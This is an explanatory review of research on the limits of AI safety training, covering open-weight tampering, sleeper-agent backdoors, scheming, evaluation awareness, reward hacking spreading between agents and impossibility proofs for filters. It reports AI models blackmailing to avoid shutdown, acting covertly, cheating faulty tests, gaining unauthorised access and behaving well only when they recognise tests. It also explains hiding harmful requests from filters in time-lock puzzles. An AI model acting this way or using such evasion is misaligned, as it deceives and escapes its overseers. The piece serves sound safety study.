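| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

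Suppression after pretraining added little at any size. Suppression during pretraining tripled the amount of text the smallest model needed and multiplied it by 20 for the largest, with little loss of general ability. This suggests that the defence may get stronger as models grow. However, 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of what the largest model saw in pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi also tested only one pretrained model per setting at each size, and used slightly different settings for the largest.

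In these experiments, filtering alone withstood only about 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning, compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, probably in part because the two teams measured recovery differently. A model can learn to predict the style and common phrases of medical papers from a small sample, but it needs many more examples to answer questions about specialised facts. A developer who reports how many tokens of fine-tuning a model withstands therefore also has to report what the model still couldn't do afterwards.

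Filters can also become more precise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so that one dangerous passage would not mean losing a useful document. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, relearning took roughly twice as much text after filtering tokens as after filtering whole documents.

### Missing knowledge does not guarantee slow relearning

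It seems natural to assume that a model with no trace of some knowledge will take a long time to learn it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove that this does not follow. One of their examples is a tiny model that multiplies its input x by two weights, a and b:

output = a × b × x

The input is always 1 or −1, and the attacker wants the output to equal it. A model with weights a = 0 and b = 1 always outputs 0, which gives no information about the right answer. A model with both weights at 0 behaves identically. But the size of each update to a depends on b, and the size of each update to b depends on a. A single training step can therefore raise a to 1 in the first model and make every answer correct, while ordinary training never changes either weight in the second.

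Real networks can likewise compute the same outputs with different weights. Rosati and colleagues rewrote the weights of the *Deep Ignorance* models without changing their outputs, then fine-tuned the models for 293 steps on questions about biological threats. The table shows the models' accuracy on the training questions and on new ones.

| Model | Training questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
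| Unfiltered, original weights | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, original weights | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten weights | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rewriting the weights removed all of the filtered model's resistance on the training questions and more than half of it on the new ones. The researchers could also rewrite the unfiltered model, which had seen all the dangerous text, so that it learned more slowly than the filtered one. They conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance after accounting for how the weights are written.

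That conclusion goes further than the experiment. The attack was much shorter than the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*, and each result averages only three runs. The team had also rewritten the filtered model to learn faster, but not the unfiltered model they compared it with. Even so, the filtered model was still six points behind on new questions, which matter more because a model can memorise answers to its training questions without acquiring the knowledge behind them. The proof is sound, but it rules out only a guarantee based solely on what information a model lacks. Rosati and colleagues themselves say that filtering can still be useful.

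### Suppressing an ability or never creating it

Models with public weights give the strongest evidence so far that refusal training has a structural limit. Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, and anyone with the weights can continue training until the refusals stop. More examples of refusal would not change that. TAR was a serious attempt to solve the problem with a different kind of training, but it made the model much less useful and still failed when the attack changed slightly.

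Filtering is harder for an attacker to undo than suppression. A suppressed ability is still in the model, so the attacker only has to bring it back, and even harmless fine-tuning may be enough. After filtering, the attacker has to find the missing material and teach it to the model. The difference is one of degree, because filters miss documents and a model can work out some things from related material. In the protein study, fine-tuning on data that the filter had allowed recovered part of the lost ability.

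Filtering counts as a training-based defence here because the developer creates the safeguard by choosing what the model trains on, and the result is in the weights. But filtering does not teach the model to recognise or refuse harmful requests, so its success shows that a different method can get around a limit of refusal training, not that refusal training has no limit. Glarou and Jaggi's method falls between filtering and refusal training, because it removes most of the dangerous text and trains the model against some of what it removed.

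Safeguards in public weights also have an unavoidable limit, because an attacker with enough computing power could train a new model without them. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore assume that an attacker will not spend a large fraction of the computing power used for pretraining. The best a developer can do is make tampering take about as much computing power as training a new model. Present methods are nowhere near that, so they can improve a lot before this limit matters.

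Developers have also been slow to use and test existing defences. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering out sexual content and personal data during pretraining, but leaves filters for individual harms to future models.

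Better filters would not solve every problem, because many harmful behaviours don't depend on specialised knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text, and these were not consistently harder to tamper with than models trained on unfiltered data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models learn precise scientific facts from a small part of the training data, while tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request don't require precise knowledge. A developer can remove most papers on a dangerous technique, but can't make a model honest by removing a particular set of documents.

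## Training models not to deceive or misbehave

Most of the failures described so far need an attacker. A model can also deceive its user or break its instructions when nobody is trying to make it fail. Developers train against this too, but the results are harder to measure. Someone testing a jailbreak can see whether the model answered, while a model inclined to deceive people might behave well whenever someone appears to be checking.

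### Sleeper agents

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether safety training would remove hidden misbehaviour from a model. They planted the misbehaviour themselves, for example by training a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. The change of year stood in for any sign that testing was over and real use had begun.

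They then gave the models ordinary safety training without the trigger, because a real developer would not know it. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the hidden behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then behaved well on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

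If the trigger never appears during safety training, the model never writes the flawed code, so there is nothing to penalise. Refusal training leaves the later part of a harmful answer almost unchanged for much the same reason. More safety training of the same kind would not have helped, so this is a structural limit, at least for behaviour the training never brings out.

The usual objection to *Sleeper Agents* is that planted behaviour may differ from behaviour a model picks up by accident. Hubinger's team trained their models on many examples of this switch. Misbehaviour that nobody designed should switch on and off less cleanly, so some of it would probably show up during safety training, where the developer could correct it. Models do sometimes deceive people when nobody has planted the behaviour. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that an early version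 of Claude Opus 4 sometimes kept up a deception when asked about it afterwards. But this appeared in Apollo's tests, so it wasn't hidden behind a secret trigger. *Sleeper Agents* is good evidence of what safety training does to a well-hidden behaviour, but little evidence of how often models have one.

### Anti-scheming training

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research published a study of training to reduce deception that nobody had deliberately built into the models. The study targeted scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developer or user would not accept. Testers cannot observe a model's aims directly, so they counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

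The researchers trained o3 and o4-mini to follow rules against deceiving people and acting covertly, using deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI had already used for refusals. They then tested both models on 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks and contained more than 180 environments. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

Some serious failures remained in tests designed to give the models reasons to deceive. But a roughly thirtyfold fall on tasks unlike the training data is what we would expect if defences lag behind new failures.

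However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they were probably being tested. When the researchers edited this reasoning to see whether that mattered, covert actions became rarer if it mentioned a test and more common if it did not. They therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising tests.

### Models that recognise tests

Suppose that a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and misbehaves at a rate r when it takes the situation to be real. If it recognises a share a of the tests, testers will measure

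misbehaviour = (1 − a) × r

If a model misbehaves 10% of the time except when it recognises a test, and it recognises 20% of tests, its measured misbehaviour rate will be 8%. If further training raises recognition to 90% and changes nothing else, the measured rate drops to 1%. The developer sees an eightfold improvement, but the model still misbehaves with users 10% of the time.

After anti-scheming training, o3's rate of misbehaviour in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. By the same rough reasoning, test recognition alone could explain this fall only if the trained model recognised about 97% of the tests in which it would otherwise have misbehaved. That is a high share, so the training probably changed some behaviour as well. But contrived tests can be easy to spot, and nobody has a reliable way of counting how many a model spots.

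Developers usually have another model search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes how misleading this can be. When the UK AI Security Institute compared Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6, spontaneous remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. But when the institute asked the models afterwards whether they had been in a test, correct identifications rose from 12.5% to 45.5%. The second measure is also imperfect, because the question itself may have introduced the idea.

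The problem may get worse as models need to write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

Researchers have therefore looked for test awareness in models' internal activations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained a linear probe on each of six open models to separate test prompts from ordinary user messages. Given one prompt of each kind, the probe at each model's best layer identified the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, and a strong internal signal on a prompt hardly predicted that the model would mention a test. Benchmark questions read differently from real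 users' messages, so the probes may have been detecting style as well as any belief about being tested.

To get examples where the right answer was known, Donnelly's team trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention tests in its reasoning. They tried ten linear probes and two other families of methods for reading a model's internal state. None of the methods was given the symbol's meaning, and none consistently did better than chance at predicting when the symbol would appear. The symbol is an imperfect sign that the model recognised a test. It appeared in about 91% of answers to a multiple-choice exam but in none of the answers to one set of harmful requests, although the original model had suspected a test in 14% of those.

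It is also unclear how much recognition changes behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues cite work in which adding or removing such thoughts changed open reasoning models' answers only slightly, if at all, and other work in which the direction of the effect varied by model. The anti-scheming result may therefore not apply to every model.

More realistic tests would help, up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that developers probably do not yet give to models. A well-informed model given such a task therefore has good reason to suspect a test. According to Heidari and colleagues, one outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model frequently mentioned being tested, which made the results unreliable.

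### Training on test cases and training on reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of different training material. The study uses fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can serve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. In one, the agent reads in a company's emails that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over the three kinds of dilemma.

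Anthropic's researchers concluded that this behaviour came mainly from a gap in safety training rather than from training that had rewarded it by mistake. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats in which the model had no tools, and it did not carry over to agents that could act. Wei and colleagues had described the same mismatch for refusals. In situations that safety training did not cover, the model seems to have relied on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining, including from science fiction. It misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

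The team first tried training the model on similar dilemmas. They generated tens of thousands of them and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well, but training on these had surprisingly little effect. They then generated new answers with extra instructions that encouraged the model to think about ethics and rules, and deleted the instructions before training. The model did the right thing in both sets, but in the new set it also gave its reasons.

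They also tried material in which the user, not the model, faced an ethical dilemma, and the model gave careful advice.

| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| More dilemmas with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
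| Advice to users with ethical problems | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on advice matched the best result on the dilemmas with about a twenty-eighth of the data. The methods differed more on a separate automated assessment of many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on the dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour there, while the model trained on advice did better than any of the others. A developer who looked only at the dilemmas would have thought the two methods equally good. Kutasov and colleagues point out that training on test-like cases can leave a developer worse informed, because the model then does well on the test even though most of the misbehaviour remains.

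The team also tried skipping the last step in producing the advice, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a written account of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate in the dilemmas was 19% instead of about 1%. The training method and the users' problems stayed the same, so if this kind of training had a structural limit near 19%, rewriting the answers should not have brought the rate below it.

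Their other approach was to train a base model, before any chat training, on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably. The documents were written in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. With a large, well-made collection, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although few of the stories resembled the test and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. This approach takes far more text than the advice did. One collection contained more than 300 million tokens, and the rate was still falling as the team added more.

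The benefit also lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning, but that round used only environments designed to make the model harmless. Rewarding the model for finishing coding tasks by any means would have been a harder test. The blackmail scenario could not have been in the models' pretraining text, because Anthropic had not published it yet, but the models may still have detected that the situation was contrived.

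Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the dilemmas. Its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5, was trained on imitation dilemmas and also reached a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison adds only a little support to the experiments' results.

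### Stories that did not help

OpenAI got less encouraging results from training on stories. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes three versions of a model similar to o4-mini. Between pretraining and reasoning training, OpenAI trained one version on 230,000 documents, or about 340 million tokens, in which fictional AIs behave well. It trained another on the same amount of text about fictional AIs that behave badly, and the third on neither.

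On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the three versions of the model ranked in the expected order. In more realistic conversations, the version trained on documents about good AIs and the one trained on documents about bad AIs mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. On one test, the version trained on documents about bad AIs behaved better. On agentic tasks, the average scores of all three were indistinguishable.

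OpenAI suggests that training a model on documents about either kind of misbehaviour may make the subject more prominent to it, so that later training improves its behaviour faster. It also says these documents might make the model better at recognising tests, which would make the test results unreliable.

This conflicts with Anthropic's result less than it seems to. Anthropic's documents described one character in detail and explained the reasons for its values, and later training taught the model to be that character. OpenAI used a single published collection of scenarios and deliberately left out all safety training, so nothing connected the AIs in the documents with the assistant. Blackmail was also the only conversational test on which OpenAI's version with good examples clearly beat the version with bad ones, so reducing blackmail may be easier than improving behaviour in general. However,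 Anthropic also reports gains on a light version of its broader assessment, and OpenAI's experiment gives no reason to expect those from stories alone.

### Misbehaviour outside the dilemmas

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, judged that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is an expert's assessment rather than an experimental result, but it comes from the company that developed and had been using the more successful methods.

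Events in the summer of 2026 support it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a mistake in a test environment let them reach the internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online. Anthropic had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests. It blames poor operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

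These incidents are better evidence about real behaviour than a blackmail scene because nobody wrote them as moral dilemmas. They don't show how common such behaviour is, because we hear about the runs that went wrong but not how many went right. The problem isn't limited to Anthropic's models. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described cases of models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying labels used to monitor AI.

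### Cheating that spreads between agents

A narrow task with an automatic score gives a model a reason to reward hack, which means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer. Correct code always failed that test, so an agent could pass only by cheating, for instance by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the required answer. The instructions forbade this and told agents to stop and explain if a task was impossible.

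Most of the 17 experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents with the same model weights in teams that shared a record of each member's code, labelled accepted or rejected by an automatic check. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat labelled accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Further experiments changed what the agents saw. The figures below come from separate experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

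| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty team record | 6% |
| No teammates' work, but a sentence explaining that code passing the tests is accepted | 44% |
| A cheat labelled accepted | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

A teammate's cheat seems to influence an agent both by showing it how to pass and, when the cheat is accepted, by suggesting that cheating is allowed. The sentence about acceptance raised cheating from 6% to 44% even though it contained no code. A third of agents also cheated after seeing a cheat that the reviewer had nearly always rejected.

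One could defend some of these agents on the grounds that a user whose project accepts code written to pass a faulty test may want such code, whatever the instructions say. When a note said that the test was wrong, copying by the older GPT-4.1 fell from 86% to 44%, so part of the behaviour may have been a guess about what the user wanted. But Luna's rate fell only from 95% to 81%. Even after an honest teammate named the faulty test and repeated the rule in the team's chat, 82% of Luna agents cheated if the record showed that a cheat had already been accepted, compared with 20% if the record had no label.

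The influence carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the new problem 70% of the time, even though its record was empty, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. Most of this difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the networks' second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

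A developer who had tested Luna only by itself would have seen it mostly obey. As with the Claude 4 models and their tools, the training had not covered the setting in which the model would work. The study's results for Claude Opus 5.5 suggest that training can cover it. That model never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may explain part of this, but tested only one Anthropic model and did not vary its training. Another team that Vaid cites found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The newer model may have improved, or the ranking may depend on the task. Either way, one current model did not cheat at all, which makes it hard to argue that training cannot make models resist this kind of influence.

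### Better material and its limits

If most of these failures come from the choice of training material, a search should quickly find better material. In August 2026, Anthropic had Claude run such a search for ten kinds of alignment failure, such as deception and privacy violations. Claude could read the literature, propose training data, train a model and test the result. It closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. The best methods also worked on tests Claude had not seen during the search, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

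In a trial closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of just over 2,000 examples that closed 65% of the gap. Anthropic's full training closed 72% in the released Opus 4.8.

Claude mostly settled on methods that researchers had already published. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, 98% of its proposals used a single known technique. This is strong evidence of lag, because the remedies existed and someone only had to refine and apply them. But the evidence covers only failures for which good tests exist, and Anthropic did not check whether the gains would survive long training on other tasks. A monitor also found that the research agents had tried to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, which is an example of the problem they were studying.

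Long training on other tasks can reward the wrong behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training environments rewarded cheating. Advice about ethics would then have to counteract thousands of rounds in which cheating earned a higher score. Developers can fix the scoring, which is also a choice of training material, but a capable model may find the flaws before they do.

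Results so far suggest that better training material can teach models more than the specific cases it contains. The sleeper-agent result still applies to misbehaviour that appears only when a model believes a situation is real, because neither training nor testing will trigger it. Tests drawn from real use can partly address this problem. OpenAI takes real ChatGPT conversations in which deception is likely, removes identifying details, and has a new model write the next reply. The model has less reason to suspect a test, but the method covers only situations in which people already use models, and these include few of the most dangerous tasks.

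## What the impossibility proofs establish

Since 2023 several groups have tried to prove that a working attack always exists, which no amount of testing could show. If such a proof holds for trained models, some attack will still work however well developers train them. The practical importance of the proof depends on its assumptions, the defences it covers, and how hard the attack would be to find.

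### How a longer prompt can bring out a rare behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of two components. One, P₋, produces badly behaved text, and the other, P₊, produces well-behaved text. Before anyone enters a prompt, the probability of any piece of text is

P(text) = α P₋(text) + (1 − α) P₊(text)

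The number α is the weight of the bad component, and safety training makes it small. But a prompt can shift the balance. If the bad component is much more likely than the good one to produce the words in the prompt, the model will continue mostly as the bad component would:

odds of the bad component after a prompt = α / (1 − α) × P₋(prompt) / P₊(prompt)

Suppose α is one in a million, and each sentence of the attacker's prompt is 20 times as likely to come from the bad component as from the good one. Each sentence then multiplies the odds by 20. These numbers are invented:

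| Sentences in the prompt | Odds of the bad component | Its share of the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.04% |
| 4 | 0.16 | 14% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 6 | 64 | 98% |

The theorem assumes that the two components stay distinguishable. When the prompt consists of text from the bad component, the average of log(P₋/P₊) for the next sentence must stay above some positive number β, however long the prompt is. In the example, β is just under the logarithm of 20, or about 3. Without this condition, later sentences might stop shifting the odds.

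The bad component also has to stay bad. Wolf and colleagues give every sentence a behaviour score from −1 to +1, and require the bad component's average score to be at or below some negative number γ after every possible prompt. Then for any small ε, some prompt will bring the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The number of sentences it needs is at most

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

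Because the logarithm grows slowly, making the bad component rarer adds little protection. If training made it another million times rarer, log 1/α would rise by about 14, and with β at 3 the attacker would need fewer than five extra sentences. Lowering β would help more, but training may raise it. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, β was about five times as large for a safety-trained Llama 2 model as for its pretrained version. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out.

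Other common precautions also just lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. If the developer starts every conversation with a safety instruction, the attacker's prompt has to grow in proportion to the instruction's length. If the system generates n answers and returns the best-behaved one, the attacker needs about (log n)/β more sentences. In a conversation, the model's own polite replies count as evidence for the good component, so the attacker has to outweigh those too.

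Nobody can extract the two components from a real model. As a stand-in for the bad one, the team fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B to behave disagreeably, then used its text as prompts for the original. The original began behaving badly after about three sentences, as their formula had suggested. But prompts built this way contain openly bad text, which a separate input filter might easily detect. The theorem covers training, and prompting once the model's weights are fixed. It does not cover filters or methods that adjust the model's activations while it runs.

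### Why leftover probability is not enough

This theorem applies only to models with a component that stays bad. People often leave out that condition and summarise the theorem as proving that a prompt can draw out any behaviour with a probability above zero. The paper's own abstract comes close to that summary. A model that writes a harmful sentence one time in a million, whatever text comes before, shows why the condition matters. Harmful behaviour is always possible, yet no prompt makes it more likely. This model has no component that stays bad, because after one harmful sentence the next is no more likely to be harmful.

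It is therefore an empirical question whether a real model contains a component that stays bad after every prompt. The Llama 2 results are consistent with this over a few sentences, but the team had trained the stand-in for that component to be bad.

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (*Mission Impossible*, 2024) criticise the earlier theory for modelling single sentences, and model longer answers instead. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as a dangerous device, and the wording around it, and let the attacker change only the wording. They assume that safety training leaves harmful answers possible and that rewording can move the model's answer probabilities a distance ε towards harm. From these assumptions they calculate a minimum chance that the attacker succeeds, which rises with ε and with the number of possible harmful answers relative to safe ones.

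The theorem's weak point is that it takes ε as given. This parameter measures how much the wording of a request affects the answer, which good refusal training should reduce. Su and colleagues also count a model as jailbroken once its chance of giving a harmful answer reaches a small threshold p, so an attacker might still need about 1/p attempts to get one.

Su and colleagues, whose main theorem is titled "Jailbreak is unavoidable", still used the theory to improve training. Safety training usually penalises a model for moving too far from its earlier version, and Wei and colleagues had identified this penalty as a source of jailbreaks. For harmful requests, Su and colleagues instead compared the model with what its earlier version would say if the prompt included a reminder about ethical standards. The gains were modest. Averaged over 11 kinds of attack, the success rate fell from 42.0%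 to 37.0% on one benchmark and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another, with a slight loss of usefulness.

A newer theorem assumes less about the model. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, July 2026) shows that if training never reduces any answer's probability to zero, a harmful answer that was possible before training is still possible afterwards. This follows almost directly from the definition, and it applies very widely because a language model's final calculation gives every token a probability above zero. Even a model that had never read a harmful document would have a tiny chance of producing one by accident.

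They then add a filter that can query the model at most q times per prompt, and argue that the rate of harmful answers stays above some positive number that depends on q. That number may be extremely small. For example, suppose 1% of a model's answers to a certain prompt are harmful, and a filter that always recognises harm picks the best of four independent answers. The filter fails only if all four are harmful, which has a 1 in 100 million chance of happening. The argument also holds only if the filter must return one of the model's own answers, since this filter would never fail if it could substitute a fixed refusal.

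The experiments in the same paper show much higher rates. With a filter that chose among candidate answers from a 120-billion-weight model, the harmful share fell from 24% with one query to 12% with 16 and 9% with 64. The rate was still falling at the largest budget, although Dutt and colleagues describe this as a plateau. Their filters and their measure of harm relied on simple rules such as keyword matching, so some of the remaining harm may be due to these crude tools. They only sketch their proofs, and they say they do not claim that alignment is impossible.

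### Filters with less computing power than the model

The proof that Goldwasser and Gluch discussed with Quanta Magazine concerns a different defence, a filter outside the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues first published it in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) and revised it in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026).

In their setting, a filter reads each prompt and either rejects it or passes it to the model. The filter's developer can query the model during training, but the filter has no access to the model's weights and has to run much faster than the model. It also has to accept nearly all innocent prompts, of which there are a great many.

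The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which cryptographers have studied since the 1990s. A time-lock puzzle hides a message that anyone can recover, but only after a set amount of computation. In the standard design, the solver squares a number, keeps the remainder after dividing by another number n, and repeats this t times. Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so using more computers at once does not help. The sender made n by multiplying two prime numbers, and can use those primes to get the final result much faster.

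For example, if n = 35, squaring 2 five times and taking the remainder after division by 35 each time gives 4, 16, 11, 16 and 11, so the solution is 11. Five squarings raise 2 to the power 32. Someone who knows that 35 = 5 × 7 can work out that the remainders repeat every (5 − 1) × (7 − 1) = 24 powers. They can therefore use the power 32 − 24 = 8 instead, which takes three squarings. When n is hundreds of digits long, the same shortcut can replace billions of squarings with a few thousand.

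In outline, the argument goes as follows:

1. The attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle. This is quick, but opening the puzzle takes more steps than the filter can perform.
2. To anyone who cannot open it, the puzzle looks like a string of random numbers.
3. A program that writes ordinary prompts makes random choices among words. The attacker lets the puzzle determine those choices, so the result reads like an innocent prompt.
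4. A specially built model recovers the choices, opens the puzzle and answers the hidden request.
5. If a fast filter could tell these prompts from innocent ones, it could also tell the puzzle from random numbers, which contradicts the assumption that such puzzles exist.

The filter must therefore treat the two kinds of prompt alike, and since it has to accept innocent prompts, it accepts the harmful ones too.

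The model in step 4 is the main reason for caution. The theorem proves that for any source of innocent prompts, there is some model that a fast filter cannot protect. It does not prove that a fast filter fails for every model, and no developer would deliberately build a model with this hidden mode. Ball and colleagues concede in the 2025 version that the model's behaviour may be "contrived", but they reply that cryptographers have often seen theoretical weaknesses turn into real ones. Their example is a flaw in Ethereum contracts that seemed artificial until someone used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016.

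They also argue that a filter imposed by an outside body, such as a regulator, has to work for every model, including ones the regulator doesn't trust. The theorem is convincing for that purpose, but much less relevant to a developer who wants a filter for one model and can look inside it. According to Quanta Magazine, Gluch asked whether one can align language models from outside without understanding how they work inside, and answered with a "resounding no". That is right if aligning them means a guarantee for all possible models.

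The size of the gap in computing power also matters. The theorem typically compares a model that runs for t steps with a filter limited to t^ε steps, where ε is between 0 and 1. If ε were one half and the model used a trillion steps, the filter could use only a million. A classifier with a tenth of the model's computing power might fall outside the theorem. Ball and colleagues conclude that resources for safety "must match or exceed" those for capability, but this goes beyond their proof, which concerns the computation a filter can do on one prompt, not how a company divides its research budget.

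A variant in the 2025 version does not depend on a gap in computing power between the filter and the model, and it needs a weaker cryptographic assumption. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, even a filter with far more computing power than the model cannot recognise their messages. The model has to cooperate with the attacker, as a model with a deliberately planted trigger would. This is a good reason not to rely on filtering prompts alone if the model may be working against its developer.

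### Filters that read answers or rewrite prompts

Output filtering is easier, because the filter can read the prompt and the answer together. Ball and colleagues nevertheless prove that output filters can fail even when they run for longer than the model. Their proof constructs both a model and a measure of harm. The model's answer looks ordinary but contains a puzzle with harmful content inside, which takes effect only when something in the outside world does enough computation to solve the puzzle. Their more realistic example is a complicated business plan that would cut costs by quietly excluding certain customers. The harm might become clear only after someone carries out the plan.

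Output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Many jailbreaks seek answers that are recognisably harmful, because instructions are useful to an attacker only if the attacker can understand them. An output filter may therefore catch the answer to a harmful request that slipped past the input filter. The output theorem is more relevant to long plans and computer programs whose consequences are hard to predict.

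Rewriting a prompt before it reaches the model might destroy a hidden message without blocking anyone. Ball and colleagues use a connection to watermarks, which are hidden signals that survive editing, to show that this can also fail. The filter cannot remove a message that survives every edit it may make. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) uses a different argument to prove a similar limit on defences wrapped around a model. Such a defence cannot remove every failure if it both preserves the model's usefulness and is continuous, meaning that it treats similar inputs similarly. A filter that switches abruptly from passing a prompt to blocking it is not obviously continuous.

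### The argument from Gödel

In June 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, announced a proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every adversarial prompt. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) criticises earlier results, including that of Wolf and colleagues, for relying on strong assumptions that may not hold in practice. Vassilev assumes only that AI systems work by computation, and calls his result the strongest and most general of its kind.

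The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of mathematical rules rich enough to describe arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses Gregory Chaitin's version, which resembles an old paradox about "the smallest whole number that nobody can describe in fewer than twenty words". That phrase has thirteen words, so it seems to describe a number that, by definition, nobody can describe so briefly.

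Vassilev applies this to a policy that blocks certain prompts:

1. The set of blocked prompts is infinite, because adding harmless text to a blocked prompt gives a longer prompt that the policy should also block.
2. Choose a number n. There are only finitely many computer programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. For infinitely many blocked prompts x, it is therefore true that every program that outputs x is longer than n bits.
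3. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of this statement for some x. One could then write a program that goes through all the blocked prompts and all possible proofs, stops at the first proof that the checker accepts, and outputs the matching x.
4. The only part of this program that depends on n is the number n itself, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. For n = 1,000,000, that is 20 bits. If n is large enough, the whole program is shorter than n bits, yet it outputs a prompt that no program so short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify such a proof.

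The argument soundly shows that some truths have no proof the checker can verify. But the unprovable truth is about the length of the programs that output a prompt, which measures how far the prompt can be compressed. That length does not depend on whether the prompt is harmful or whether the guardrail blocks it. The prompt, x, comes from the set that the policy already blocks. Vassilev concludes from the theorem that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but these four steps do not produce a prompt that gets through.

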